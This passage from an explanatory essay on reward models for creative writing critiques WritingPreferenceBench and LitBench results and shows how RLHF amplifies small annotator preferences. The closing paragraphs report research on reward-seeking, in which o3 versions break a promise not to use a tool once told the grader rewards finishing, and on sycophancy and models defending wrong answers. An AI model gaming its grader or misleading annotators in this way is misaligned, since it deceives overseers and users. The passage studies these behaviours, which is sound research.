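| AceMath-7B | Standard | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Standard | 62.6% | 55.6% |
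| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Standard | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The three reasoning models average 64.6% across both languages. In English, the best standard model matches the second-best reasoning model, so the claimed advantage of reasoning comes largely from one model.

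The low average for standard models is also doubtful. NVIDIA built AceMath to score maths solutions, so its failure on stories is unsurprising. AceMath's English results are identical to Skywork-Gemma's in seven of the eight genres, and in the eighth they are 48.0% and 49.0%. Two such different models are very unlikely to match this closely, so one row is probably a copying error. Ying and colleagues also call the standard models' average indistinguishable from chance, but 62.6% on 1,200 pairs is far above chance.

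The paper emphasizes how widely each model's accuracy varies between genres. On Chinese poetry, AceMath scored 18.2% and Skywork-Gemma 81.8%. Nearly all the published scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests about 11 pairs, although the paper states a minimum of 20 for each category. AceMath therefore got about two pairs right and Skywork-Gemma about nine. Someone flipping a coin would get two or fewer right, or nine or more, about 7% of the time. The English poetry scores suggest about 25 pairs.

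The results for English scripts are harder to explain as chance. Thirteen of the 14 machine judges scored below 50%, and three of them scored 17.4%, which appears to be four of 23 pairs. These judges consistently preferred the scripts that the annotators did not.

Only four people annotated the English pairs in WritingPreferenceBench, so a low score may mean that a model's taste differs from theirs. A reward model that perfectly predicted the general readers' majority on Chakrabarty and colleagues' imitations of famous authors would have matched the trained readers on at most 61% of pairs.

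The team also did not fully control for length and errors. The lengths of the preferred English responses varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones, which could not happen if the two responses in each pair were close in length. The scoring guide allowed a 1 for serious faults, such as writing in the wrong language, and the typical rejected Chinese response scored 1. Still, a model that matches 81.8% of the English labels has learned a real pattern in them, which may be literary quality or something simpler.

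In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) got much better results from standard reward models by training them for the task. They used stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts and readers vote for the stories they like. A standard reward model trained on 43,827 pairs picked the more popular story 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best machine judge. A model that picked a story without explanation also reached 78%, but adding written reasoning lowered this to 72%. Poor scores on WritingPreferenceBench may therefore come from unsuitable training labels rather than the design of standard reward models.

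*LitBench* also gives an example of shared error. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so the team kept only pairs in which the more popular story appeared later. The more popular story was also the longer one in 65% of pairs, so the team removed pairs until length favoured neither side. A small model trained without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy. A model trained without the length correction levelled off at 70% and strongly favoured longer stories. These two datasets had roughly nine and 23 times as many pairs as the filtered one, but both gave worse results. The test stories had passed the same filters, which somewhat favours the filtered training set.

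A reward model trained on Reddit votes only partly predicts what other readers prefer. Fein and colleagues had language models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the model's best story 57% of the time and its worst 41%, a small gap for the top and bottom picks out of 64.

### How training enlarges a small preference

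A slight preference in the labels can become a strong habit in the language model. Developers usually limit reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If training finds the ideal balance, the probability of each response *y* becomes

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose half of a model's goldfish poems rhyme, and 55% of annotators prefer the rhyming version of otherwise equal poems. The Bradley–Terry formula gives rhyme an advantage of 0.2 points. With a *β* of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of rhyme by 7.4, and 88% of the new poems rhyme.

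Random errors weaken this effect. If 20% of the labels were wrong at random, 77% of the poems would rhyme, and the developer could restore the original effect by lowering *β*. But if the 55% preference for rhyme came from a shared mistake, such as taking rhyme as a sign of effort, the model would still rhyme 88% of the time. Even if the preference is real, the 45% of readers who wanted the other version would seldom get it.

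Annotators' preference for familiar text may be one reason chatbots' writing is so uniform. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work that traces the narrowing of models' output partly to this preference. Annotators' preferences may also teach models to tell users what they want to hear. In a mathematical analysis that assumes unlimited data, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes this habit to the preferences themselves rather than to the reward model's failure to learn them.

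A language model might also learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They trained separate copies of each version on two sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other stated the reverse. In a coding test, the model had to promise not to use a tool that it needed to finish. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

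That run was designed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, and the experiment did not involve human preference labels. If training on preference labels has a similar effect, a model with information about what annotators tend to miss could use it, much as the models in Wen and colleagues' study became better at defending wrong answers.
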